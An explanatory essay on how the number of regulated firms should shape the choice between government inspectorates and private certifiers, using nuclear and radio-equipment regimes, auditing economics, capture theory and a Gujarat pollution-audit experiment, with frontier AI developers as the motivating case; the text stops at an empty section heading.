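# How the number of regulated firms should shape the choice between government inspectors and private certifiers

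## Who inspects firms, and what counts as a small or large industry

Governments that set safety rules for an industry can check whether firms follow them by employing inspectors or by accepting certificates from private companies that have examined the firm or its product. The United States does both. Federal inspectors check nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 94 reactors at 54 sites, and in fiscal year 2024 it spent about 5,960 hours inspecting and assessing each reactor. The NRC says every plant has at least two resident inspectors. Private certifiers handle radio equipment, from phones to baby monitors. They granted 43,131 certifications in 2025, according to IB-Lenhardt's *FCC Certification Market 2025* (2026). IB-Lenhardt owns the largest of those certifiers, but it worked from official records, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which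 regulates the equipment, also refers to tens of thousands of authorizations a year.

Reactors and baby monitors differ in more than the number of firms involved. A reactor accident can harm a whole region, while a faulty baby monitor mostly interferes with other people's radio signals. The contrast between them doesn't by itself show that government should inspect industries with few firms and private certifiers should inspect those with many. Lawmakers are now deciding who should inspect artificial intelligence companies, only a handful of which train the most capable general-purpose models.

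Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to separate these factors by comparing nine inspection regimes, nearly all of them American. Government bodies did more of the work where a few firms dominated the industry and where the inspection was "critical", meaning that harm could reach outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive, or the inspector would see sensitive information. Criticality seemed to matter more than concentration, but nine cases ranked on rough proxies can't settle that. Stein and colleagues also did not measure whether any of the regimes worked, so their findings are evidence of what governments tend to do, not of what they should do.

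### Who chooses, who pays, who can overrule

Lawmakers often ask for "independent" inspectors, but the term is vague. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, for example, applied it to auditors whom the audited platform picks and pays (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Outsider Oversight*). It is more useful to ask who chooses the inspector, who pays, and who can overrule the result. Most government arrangements fit one of five models.

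An in-house inspectorate consists of government employees who inspect regulated firms. In a certifier market, private certifiers compete for the business of firms that need certification. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, listed imported food, children's products, medical devices and phones as American examples in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). An appointed certifier is also private, but the regulator or a common fund picks it. Delegation means that a regulator authorizes a regulated firm's own employees to check compliance on its behalf, as the Federal Aviation Administration does at aircraft manufacturers. Agencies also use the word more loosely for any transfer of work to private bodies. A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members under a government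 agency's supervision. A well-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Model | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house inspectorate | The agency | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Senior agency officials, then the courts |
| Certifier market | The inspected firm | The inspected firm | The agency, by revoking the certificate or the certifier's recognition |
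| Appointed certifier | The regulator or a common fund | Usually the regulator or the fund | The regulator |
| Delegation | The firm, usually with the regulator's approval | The firm | The regulator, by taking the decision back |
| SRO | The SRO's management | Member firms, through dues | The supervising agency |

An inspector's independence depends less on who pays than on whether the payer can switch to another inspector. An in-house inspectorate can be funded by industry fees, which Stein and colleagues suggest as part of the funding for AI inspection, without depending on any one firm's goodwill, because no firm can hire a different inspectorate. A private certifier has to think about being hired again, which encourages leniency when the inspected firm does the hiring and good work when a public body does, though public tendering is slow. Stein and colleagues add that good work under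 public hiring is the ideal case, and that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

Appointed certifiers are also rare. Raji and colleagues tabulated thirteen audit systems, from organic food to nursing homes. In all nine that use private auditors, the audited firm selects and pays them. In the four where the regulator selects and pays, the auditors are public employees. Raji and colleagues favour private auditors who are picked by the regulator or paid from a central fund, but none of the thirteen systems works this way, so anyone recommending the arrangement for a new industry has only a short track record to draw on.

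A law can easily give an agency the power to overrule private certifiers. The FCC's rules (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) let it revoke a device's certification, call in samples, inspect the factory, and stop recognizing a certifier altogether. When an agency employs its own inspectors, disputes go to that agency first. For example, after inspectors recorded two violations at a Michigan reactor site, the operator had 30 days to object in writing to the agency (NRC, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2026). This works well if the agency is sound, but badly under regulatory capture, when inspectors come to serve the firms instead of the public, because the people who would hear a complaint may have been captured too.

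Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that capture is a particular danger where firms can pay far better than the government, but still argues for a strong form of in-house inspection. Public servants would read internal documents, interview staff at all levels and sit in on meetings. They would also have discretion to act on what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a product. A private certifier has no obvious equivalent of this discretion. It attests that a firm meets an existing standard, so it has little to certify against where the risks are new and the tests unsettled. Similarly, Stein and colleagues conclude from their cases that auditors selected by the firm are suitable only when people understand the risks well and the testing procedure is standard.

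Few inspection regimes are purely governmental or purely private. Stein and colleagues split an inspection into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, the operator's staff and the government both collect evidence, and the government judges it. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the private bodies.

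### Firms, concentration and inspection volume

People who call an industry small may mean that it has few firms, that a few firms hold most of the market, or that there is not much to inspect. Industries fit some of these descriptions but not others more often than one would think.

Even the number of firms depends on what one counts. The 94 American power reactors stand at 54 sites and belong to 21 parent companies. An agency needs the number of sites to plan its staff, but the number of companies is more relevant to whether inspectors can risk offending the firms they inspect.

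Market concentration has a standard measure, the Herfindahl index: square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares.

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and N equal firms score 10,000/N, so six equal firms score about 1,667. For the same number of firms, unequal shares raise the score. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues assumed six firms, two with 25 percent of the market and four with 12.5 percent, which gives 1,875. Dividing 10,000 by that score shows that the market is as concentrated as one with about 5.3 equal firms.

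Converting the index to a number of equal firms can give a figure far from the actual count. Stein and colleagues, using 2017 census data, give nuclear generation a score of 1,500, equivalent to fewer than seven equal firms, though the industry has 21 parent companies. Makers of radio and wireless equipment score 557, equivalent to about 18 firms. The aviation score of 1,030 may mislead because it comes from the census category for air transportation, meaning airlines, whereas the inspection regime the paper describes is the certification of airplanes, which far fewer companies build.

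The index also nearly ignores small firms. Suppose the six equal firms lose a tenth of the market to ten newcomers with 1 percent each. The number of firms to inspect rises from six to sixteen, but the index only falls from 1,667 to 1,360, and the newcomers together contribute just 10 of those 1,360 points. This is the right way to count for a certifier worried about losing its biggest client, but it may be quite wrong for an agency worried about dangerous products, since a firm with 1 percent of sales can still build something hazardous.

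Government can still play a role in an industry with a low score. Medical equipment makers score only 191, like an industry of about fifty equal-sized firms. Yet Stein and colleagues put the Food and Drug Administration's medical device staff at about 1,200, and the agency is directly involved in assessing complex products.

An industry's inspection volume, meaning the number of inspections it needs in a year or the hours they take, can be large even when it has few firms. Multiplying the NRC's hours per reactor by 94 reactors gives about 560,000 hours a year for 21 companies. Volume can also be modest when there are many licensees. The NRC regulates more than 2,000 licenses for medical, academic and industrial users of radioactive materials and conducts 600 to 800 inspections of them a year, which averages about one per license every three years. By agreement, 39 state governments have taken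 over the regulation of another 15,000 or more licenses. Government regulators manage these many thousands of licenses by inspecting seldom and sharing the load among states, so a large number of licensees makes private certifiers attractive but not necessary.

Volume can also jump while the number of firms hardly changes. The NRC expects a big increase in applications to license advanced reactors, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The same could happen in AI if a few developers each release many models. Stein and colleagues call the future volume of AI audits highly uncertain and warn that the size of the industry is a poor guide to it.

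### Independence, expertise and speed

To decide which inspection model suits an industry better, one needs to know what makes a good inspector. Three criteria matter most, and each is harder to assess than it sounds.

An inspector is independent if it has no stake in a favourable result. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence has to come from what inspectors report. Findings against the firm's interest are a good sign, but a raw count of them is ambiguous, because a short list may come from a careful firm or a lenient inspector. False passes, where a firm or product got through and a later check showed that it should have failed, are better evidence. Counting them requires a second check, preferably by someone else. Under the rules in the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), private certifiers must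 retest samples of the product types they certified, so each one checks its own work. Samples that the FCC itself requests are a fairer test.

Expertise is the ability to find problems that the firm missed, and the best evidence of it is a record of having done so. Where there is no such record, people use the share of technical staff instead. Stein and colleagues estimate this share at 70 to 90 percent in the government offices that check aircraft and medical devices, and at 20 to 40 percent for radio devices, where the office mainly oversees private certifiers and can manage with more generalists. But an organization with many technical staff can still miss problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with many such staff, tested face recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues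 recount that it did so only after an outside audit. The error rates turned out to differ by as much as a factor of 100.

Speed here means the time from application to decision and the length of the queue. The FCC's rules show both the appeal of private certifiers and its limits. Private bodies issue every certification, but for new kinds of technology they must first get guidance from FCC staff. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026), staff handled 1,202 such requests in 2025, and the wait can last several months. Figures on waiting times often don't exist, but the notice requires the FCC's laboratory to start publishing its own. Private certifiers also depend on the government keeping its systems open. During the federal shutdown of October 2025, IB-Lenhardt counted 31 certifications, compared with 3,897 the month before.

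Speed is the easiest of the three measures to fake, because an inspector who passes every firm can work very quickly. A fast regime deserves credit only if it passes few firms that should fail. All three measures also depend on access, since even the most honest and skilled inspector will find little if the firm controls what the inspector can see.

### Where the law draws the line

The number of firms to inspect depends partly on the industry and partly on what legislators choose to regulate. For frontier AI, Wills proposes to bar companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. A high threshold would give inspectors a few very large companies to watch, while a low one may give them dozens, including some that pose little risk. A fixed threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, so a regime that starts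 with a handful of firms may later have to inspect many more.

Radio equipment is also divided this way. Some devices need certification, while for others the supplier may declare that the product complies without using an FCC-recognized laboratory. Companies on the FCC's national security list must seek certification for all their radio equipment. Whether a firm is inspected can therefore depend on its product, its size or its identity.

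A common argument for private certifiers is that there are too many firms for the government to inspect. Sometimes that is true. In other cases, the legislature could reduce the number by raising the threshold for regulation, and the disagreement is then over how much risk to accept from the firms just below it.

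## What economic theory predicts when there are few firms to inspect

When a law covers only a handful of firms, a private certifier can't easily afford to lose one of its few possible clients, and government inspectors who deal with the same firms year after year may come to share their views. Economists have studied both problems, though mostly in other industries. The theory of certifiers grew out of financial auditing, and much of the theory of regulatory capture grew out of industries such as trucking and oil. Theory can identify which quantities matter when firms are few, but not their values, so the worked examples use invented figures.

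### Why a certifier needs many clients

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to report bad news. The classic explanation for why they would report it anyway, from DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), is that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than from one angry client.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, argue that an auditor learns about a client on the job, so later audits cost less than the first. Auditors bidding for a new client expect those savings, and competition pushes the first year's fee below cost. In later years the fee exceeds the cost and the auditor earns its investment back. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, so the client can pressure it by threatening to go. But an auditor that gives in and gets caught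 may also lose the later profits on all its other clients, and those profits act as a "collateral bond". The more clients an auditor has, the bigger the bond is compared with the profits any one client can threaten to take away.

Simunic and Stein doubted DeAngelo's argument because nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, and without that there are no later profits to lose. They also found part of the argument vague. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounts and reports it. The bond gives the auditor a reason to report breaches, but it is much less clear why it should make the auditor better at discovering them.

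A simplified version, which drops the learning and the low first fees from DeAngelo's argument, shows where the number of firms comes in. Suppose N firms need certificates and k competing certifiers share them equally, so each certifier has N/k clients. Each client is worth a profit of r. One client deserves to fail. If the certifier fails it, the client leaves and the certifier loses r. If the certifier passes it, the client stays, but with probability p someone exposes the false pass. The certifier then loses all its clients and pays a penalty D. Honesty pays if

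p(Nr/k + D) ≥ r

which rearranges to

N ≥ k(1/p − D/r).

With two certifiers, a one-in-ten chance of exposure and no penalty, honesty is profitable only if there are at least 20 firms. With six firms, each certifier has three clients and would risk an expected loss of only 0.3r to save r. A penalty of 7r would raise the expected loss to r, because exposure would cost 3r in lost clients plus the 7r penalty. If a third certifier entered, each would have only two clients and the penalty would have to rise to 8r.

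Without a penalty, r cancels out and the condition becomes p ≥ k/N. Here k/N is the client share, the part of a certifier's income that comes from one client, so honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is at least as large as that share. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, cite an Australian auditing standard that suggests one client should provide no more than 15 percent of an office's fees. In an industry of six equal firms, a certifier with no other business would exceed that limit even if it certified all six, since each would provide about 17 percent of its income.

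When firms differ in size, a certifier has a stronger incentive to pass its largest client even if that client should fail. Stein and colleagues assumed a market for advanced AI with two large firms and four half their size. If fees are proportional to market share, and each of two certifiers has one large client and two small ones, the large client supplies half of its certifier's income. Without a penalty, failing that client would be in the certifier's financial interest only if the chance of exposure were at least one in two, compared with one in three if all six firms were equal. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem with their largest clients.

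### How likely exposure is, and what it costs

The result depends heavily on the chance of exposure, which may be very small. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models a market in which a false audit report comes to light only if the client goes bankrupt and investigators look into why. A false safety certificate may likewise stay hidden until there is an accident. If the chance of exposure is one in fifty, the threshold for two certifiers and no penalty rises from 20 firms to 100, and the penalty needed for six firms rises from 7r to 47r.

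A regulator can recheck firms itself instead of waiting for accidents to expose false passes. If it rechecked two of the six firms each year and always spotted a false pass, the chance of exposure would be one in three, which is just enough to deter false passes when there are two certifiers and no penalty. Rechecking is easier when there are few firms, but the regulator needs competent inspectors of its own, and they are a large part of the expense that governments hope to avoid by using certifiers.

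McLennan and Park also treat the temptation differently, as a bribe from a client in trouble. In practice the bribe might be a generous consulting contract, and the client will pay up to whatever the favourable report is worth to it. An auditor with a good reputation refuses if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the future fees it would lose, exceeds the bribe. This is much like the simplified condition, with the client's gain replacing the certifier's profit on the right-hand side. That gain could be far larger than the profit if the client needs a certificate to sell its main product. If the client offers 10r, the penalty that keeps a certifier of three firms honest rises from 7r to 97r, still assuming a one-in-ten chance of exposure. Fines that legislators set as a multiple of the certifier's fee could therefore be much too low.

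A certifier's assets also limit the penalty it can pay. McLennan and Park discuss a rival theory, Dye's 1993 "deep pockets" account, in which wealthy auditors are more careful because people who sue them can collect. A specialist certifier with three clients would probably be small, so a penalty of many times its annual profit would bankrupt it, and any amount beyond its assets would add no deterrence. Legislators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, or accept only certifiers with a rich parent company.

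Losing every client is an extreme assumption too. McLennan and Park review two British studies of publicly criticized auditors. One found that these auditors lost clients and earned less from new ones, while the other found no fall in demand. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed after its employees shredded documents. McLennan and Park suggest that ordinary criticism may do little damage while an occasional decisive scandal destroys a firm.

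Where there are few certifiers, clients may have no alternative. GAO warned that the loss of another large accounting firm would leave big American companies with even less choice of auditor. *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011), a paper on private certifiers, notes that many certifiers in the past were nonprofits or belonged to their members, which reduced the gains from shirking. Certifiers in financial markets have widely abandoned those forms. The paper also explains that reputation alone is a weak substitute because switching to another certificate is costly and new certifiers are slow to appear, so users can't credibly threaten to leave after every failure. In the simplified model, if a certifier loses only half its clients when exposed, the threshold rises from 20 firms to 40.

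DeAngelo's reasoning might suggest adding certifiers only when there are enough firms to give each one sufficient work. McLennan and Park reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their account, reputable auditors charge higher fees than the rest and stay honest for fear of losing that premium. As more auditors become reputable, the premium eventually shrinks until taking a bribe is more profitable than staying honest. They argue that DeAngelo's account is incomplete because, with free entry and equal fees, every client would move to the reputable auditors and the others would disappear, so something must keep newcomers out. This is a problem for anyone who wants a competitive certifier market, because the competition that lowers fees also reduces what certifiers lose if they are caught.

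The best evidence against this argument comes from Reynolds and Francis, who studied 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices of the biggest accounting firms that audited them in 1996. The largest client of each national firm accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the sales that the firm audited. Clients averaged around 8 percent of the sales audited by their local office, so any effect of dependence is most likely to appear there. They found no sign that dependence made auditors more lenient. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, an office's large clients were more likely to receive a warning from their auditor that they might not survive. Large clients also had less room to adjust their reported earnings.

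Reynolds and Francis think that a scandal at a large client does more harm to an auditor's reputation and brings bigger lawsuits. In the simplified model, the penalty therefore grows with the size of the client and can exceed the temptation. That is encouraging, but the offices they studied belonged to firms with thousands of other clients. A national firm has a strong reason to stop one office from risking the whole firm's reputation over one customer, while a stand-alone certifier with three clients has no head office to restrain it.

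### When the threshold disappears

The threshold exists only because a client that fails certification can switch to another certifier. If the regulator appoints and pays the certifier, the client can't threaten to leave. The right-hand side of the condition becomes zero, and honesty is more profitable for the certifier regardless of the number of firms. Field experiments have tested the effect of changing who pays.

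The threshold also disappears if the law requires a certificate and there is only one certifier, because a firm that fails cannot go elsewhere. The formula assumes that it can, so the threshold of ten firms it gives for k = 1 does not apply. A monopolist that charges for each examination might even earn more by failing a firm, which would then have to pay for another.

A certifier with no temptation to please clients may still not be diligent. Ho's (2019) accounting dissertation found that audit quality was highest at intermediate levels of competition, because a monopolist has little reason to make an effort, while fierce competition pushes auditors toward other sources of income, such as consulting. Alessandro Lizzeri showed that, in a certain class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, while competition can lead certifiers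 to reveal everything they know. A regulator that wants to know how risky each product is may therefore learn too little from a monopolist. It could require more detail in the certifier's terms of appointment, if it knows what to ask for.

An appointed certifier can still have an incentive to be lenient. If the regulator is under pressure to approve products quickly, a certifier that hopes for reappointment has a reason to be quick and agreeable. Clients that can't withdraw their fees can also still offer the certifier a bribe or a well-paid job.

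### One team or several

Honest certifiers are of little use if they can't find the problems. A team that can test a new and complicated technology is expensive before it inspects anything, because it needs specialists, equipment and secure premises. Call this fixed cost F a year for each team. Suppose that each firm inspected adds a cost of v if the team is public and a lower cost of v′ if it is private. One public team costs F + vN a year, and k private teams cost kF + v′N. The public team is cheaper until the number of firms reaches

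N = (k − 1)F/(v − v′).

If each team has fixed costs of $30 million a year and a public team spends $2 million more per firm on inspections than private teams do, one public team costs the same as three private teams when there are 30 firms. With six firms, the public team saves $60 million a year on fixed costs and spends $12 million more on inspections, a net saving of $48 million.

The result depends heavily on the fixed cost. At $3 million a team, the private teams become cheaper once there are more than three firms. Fixed costs are likely to be high where inspectors have to invent the tests. They would be lower for a certifier that already employs the right people for other work, such as a company that tests software security, because only the extra spending counts toward the fixed cost.

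Financial auditing gives some idea of how many clients a team needs. Albrecht, Miller and Murphy (2022) estimated that most audit firms or offices can reach their lowest average cost with fewer than ten clients. If that held for a newer kind of inspection, an industry of 30 firms could comfortably support three teams. With only six firms, three teams would have two clients each, which may well be too few. But auditing standards are long settled, so the comparison probably understates how much scale matters where the tests are still changing.

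The formula also depends on there being several private teams. If k = 1, the threshold drops to zero, so a single private certifier would be cheaper than the public team however few firms there were. The public option looks good at six firms because it avoids duplicating the fixed cost. A government could get the same saving by appointing one private certifier for the whole industry.

### Queues

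Pooling also affects speed. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one team handles them one at a time, and the length of each review varies randomly around an average. The average time from request to decision, in years, is

time = 1/(capacity − demand),

with both quantities measured in reviews per year. Suppose six firms each need four reviews a year, or 24 in all. A single team that can do 30 a year takes 1/6 of a year, or two months. Now split the same staff into three separate teams, each with a third of the firms. Each team can do ten reviews a year and receives eight, so the average time is 1/2 of a year, or six months.

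Small increases in demand can cause very long delays. At 29 reviews a year, a review takes one year with the single team and three years with the three separate teams. Demand has risen by about a fifth, but the wait is six times as long.

The model overstates the single team's advantage by assuming that the whole staff works on one review at a time and finishes it in about 12 days on average, while a team a third of the size needs about 36. Some reviews won't go faster with more people. A fairer comparison keeps three small teams but sends each new review to whichever team is free. The standard formula for a queue with several servers then gives an average time of about two and a half months at 24 reviews a year, and a little over a year at 29. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore comes from sharing one queue, which private certifiers could also do.

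In practice, firms may not switch to a certifier with a shorter queue. A certifier that already knows a firm's systems can inspect them more cheaply, as DeAngelo's argument assumes, so firms will tend to stay with the one they have. Some will also be reluctant to show trade secrets to three certifiers when they could use one. A regulator could assign the jobs itself, which would also stop firms from choosing their own certifier.

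Private supply may also grow faster. If long waits push up fees, certifiers have a reason to hire. When 29 reviews arrive each year and each of the three separate teams raises its annual capacity from ten to 13, the average time drops from three years to about three and a half months, while a public team stuck at 30 still takes a year. A government inspectorate often has to wait for the legislature to approve money for more staff, and government procedure slows it further. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the cost of federal reviews, including delay. The private advantage depends on the supply of specialists. If the field has only a few hundred qualified people, three certifiers all trying to expand will mostly hire from each other and from the government.

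### Who should employ a single inspector

When there are few firms, pooling their inspections under one inspector is cheaper and faster, and a single compulsory certifier has no reason to fear losing clients. These advantages do not determine whether the inspector should be a government agency or a private body under contract.

Oliver Williamson's *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) explains why such a contract may go badly. A government may have many bidders at first, but the winner learns things on the job that its rivals don't know, so there may be only one serious candidate at renewal. Williamson called this a small-numbers problem, and it is worst where people are willing to exploit their position and the contract can't cover everything that might happen. An inspectorate's employees also acquire knowledge that is hard to replace, but their employer can give them new instructions without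 renegotiating a contract.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when contracting out lowers quality. Their main example was prisons. A manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving the service. The benefit to society B and the cost of the service C are

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e).

Effort to cut costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), while effort to improve quality raises it by β(i), net of its cost. The contract is too vague to forbid or require either change, so what happens depends on who controls the facility. A contractor can cut costs without permission but gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A government employee needs permission for both. The government could also replace the employee and still use part of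 the idea, so the employee can bargain only over the remaining fraction, written λ, and gets half of that.

Suppose an inspector finds a way to save $1 million a year that lowers the value of inspection by $800,000. A private contractor keeps the full $1 million, so it has a strong reason to look for such savings. A government employee gets at most half of the $200,000 net gain. If the idea instead raises the value of inspection by $1 million, the contractor gets $500,000. The employee gets the same if irreplaceable, and less otherwise.

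In Hart and colleagues' model, contractors try too hard to cut costs, and government employees don't try hard enough to cut costs or make improvements. Contracting out is better if cutting costs does little harm, or if there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weak incentives. In-house provision is better if the harm nearly cancels out the savings, as long as improvements don't matter much or public employees are almost as motivated as contractors to make them. Contracting out is always cheaper, but quality can be higher or lower.

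It is hard to write a contract that lists every test for a risk that people don't yet understand, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an inspector skipped something. Both problems favour using government employees as inspectors. But a new field needs better tests, and a private contractor has at least as much reason as a government employee to invent them. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost saving never exceeds the saving itself. They acknowledge that this important assumption could fail, and it looks doubtful for safety inspection, where leaving out a cheap test could allow an expensive disaster. Dropping the assumption strengthens the case for government inspectors.

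The number of firms affects how much competition certifiers face and how easily a government inspector can be replaced. Hart and colleagues argue that competition between suppliers strengthens the case for contracting out when the people using a service can judge its quality and go elsewhere. An industry of six firms leaves little room for rival certifiers, and the people at risk from an unsafe product can't judge the inspection. In a field with few experts, a good government inspector is hard to replace, which in their model brings public incentives closer to private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes that part of the model, attributing the weak incentives of public managers to budgets that the government is too ready to top up. If so, how an inspectorate is funded would matter more than how easily it could replace its staff.

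Politicians may also choose for their own benefit. Hart and colleagues show that a politician who takes bribes will prefer to privatize, even when it is inefficient, because a private contract is worth more to the person who gets it than a government job that can be taken away. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will keep too much work in-house. The contract to be an industry's only certifier would be valuable to its holder, and so to a politician who takes bribes.

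### Why few firms may find it easier to capture an inspectorate

An in-house inspectorate keeps its income whether or not it fails a firm. Its main weakness is political, and having few firms to inspect can also make that weakness worse. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones because each member gets a large part of any benefit, so it may be worth paying for even if others don't contribute.

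Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and would save an industry $30 million by weakening its inspections. With six equal firms, each would gain $5 million, so any three could share the cost and come out ahead. With 300 equal firms, each would gain only $100,000. More than 100 would have to share the cost to come out ahead, and each would hope that the others would pay. The public who bear the risk are an even larger group, and each person may have very little reason to get involved.

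Stigler built a theory of regulation on this kind of reasoning. An industry that wants favours from the state has to provide politicians with votes and money. Stigler thought it usually gets its way because the benefits to the industry are large and the cost to each voter is too small to notice. He argued that, as a rule, industries obtain regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. He also expected every industry with enough influence to use it to keep out new competitors. This suggests that inspection carries a danger besides leniency. A few established firms might welcome a demanding inspectorate if its fees and procedures were too much for a newcomer.

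Stigler thought a more concentrated industry could plausibly spend more on a campaign for legislation, but he treated this only as a conjecture because economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. He also thought that the smallest industries were effectively shut out of politics unless they had some special advantage. So having few firms is a political advantage mainly for an industry that is also rich.

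The evidence was also thin. Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with railways, as the theory predicts. His second test, of when states began licensing occupations, gave weak results that he called not robust. Neither test covered inspectors or compared industries with few firms to industries with many. According to a critique in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the United States also dismantled much of its regulation of trucking and airlines within about a decade of Stigler's paper, which is hard to explain if the established firms were in control.

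Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), gave the agency a larger role. Congress relies on the agency for information about the industry, so the agency can help the industry by withholding what it knows. An interest group has more power in this theory when it benefits from inefficient regulation, where inefficiency means a wide gap between what the industry and Congress know. In the working-paper version, they reject the idea that regulation simply goes to whichever group would pay the most for it.

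The number of firms may matter less than how much outsiders can find out. A small industry may still be at a disadvantage, because Congress has little to compare an inspector's reports with. A small, specialized field is also likely to have few independent experts who could contradict those reports.

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the agency's decisions. That would mean giving inspectors less discretion over decisions worth billions to a firm, such as whether it may release a product. This conflicts with the kind of supervision Wills recommends. Discretion helps a good inspector deal with risks that nobody foresaw, but it also gives a firm more reason to influence the inspector. Legislators could limit the danger by letting inspectors delay a release only for a short time, unless a separate body agreed to extend the delay.

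When there are few firms, inspectors also have few alternative employers. An inspector who offends one company in an industry of six has offended a sixth of the firms that might later hire them for the same skills. In an industry of 300, the loss would hardly matter. Changing who pays for inspections doesn't solve this problem, and private certifiers' staff have the same career worries. Paying inspectors more would help, as would banning them from joining the industry for some years after they leave the job, though a ban also makes it harder to recruit them.

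### Which assumptions the results depend on

Having few firms to inspect weakens both private certification and government inspection. Each client's fees become too valuable for a private certifier to lose, though large penalties, frequent rechecks or an appointed certifier can largely fix this. Government inspectors become more vulnerable to capture, because a few rich firms can organize easily and employ many of the people with inspectors' skills. The theory of certifiers is more precise, since it yields a threshold that can be recalculated with better figures. The theory of capture has no comparable threshold, and the idea that fewer firms make capture worse rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

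| Result | Assumptions that drive it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiers need many clients to stay honest | A failed client can leave; exposure is rare; penalties are small | Appointment by the regulator, rechecks, or penalties that reflect the client's gain |
| One public team is cheaper when firms are few | High fixed costs; several private teams that each pay them in full | A single private certifier, or certifiers that share costs with other work |
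| One team is faster than several | Each firm stays with its own certifier; total staff is fixed | A shared queue, or private teams that can hire quickly |
| Contracting out harms quality | The contract can't specify good inspection; skipping tests saves money and is hard to notice | Settled tests, or a great need for new ones that contractors are better at inventing |
| Few firms capture an inspectorate more easily | The firms are rich; their opponents are scattered; outsiders can't check the inspectors' reports | Published findings, organized opponents, or less at stake in each decision |

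## Experiments and natural experiments on private inspectors

If certifiers are lenient because firms choose and pay them, their reports should become more honest when someone else chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a randomized experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

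### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because it thought the regulator's own inspections had failed. Each plant in the experiment had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The scheme's safeguards limited an audit team to 15 plants a year, barred an audit firm from staying with one plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The regulator considered the reports useless and only skimmed them.

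The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, while the other half kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
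- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These return visits were called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. These backchecks found 56 percent of readings within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85 percent, falsely passing roughly 29 percent of readings. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The backchecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

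Under the new system the rate of false passes fell from 29 percent to about 5 percent. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems and reported differently depending on who had hired them. The same auditor's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

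The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened it with closure or had its utilities cut off in over 70 percent of cases, but it did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when the excess was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed the behavior of plants that risked these penalties. Honest certification will improve safety much less if the agency that receives the certificates is unwilling to act on them.

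### Which part of the package worked

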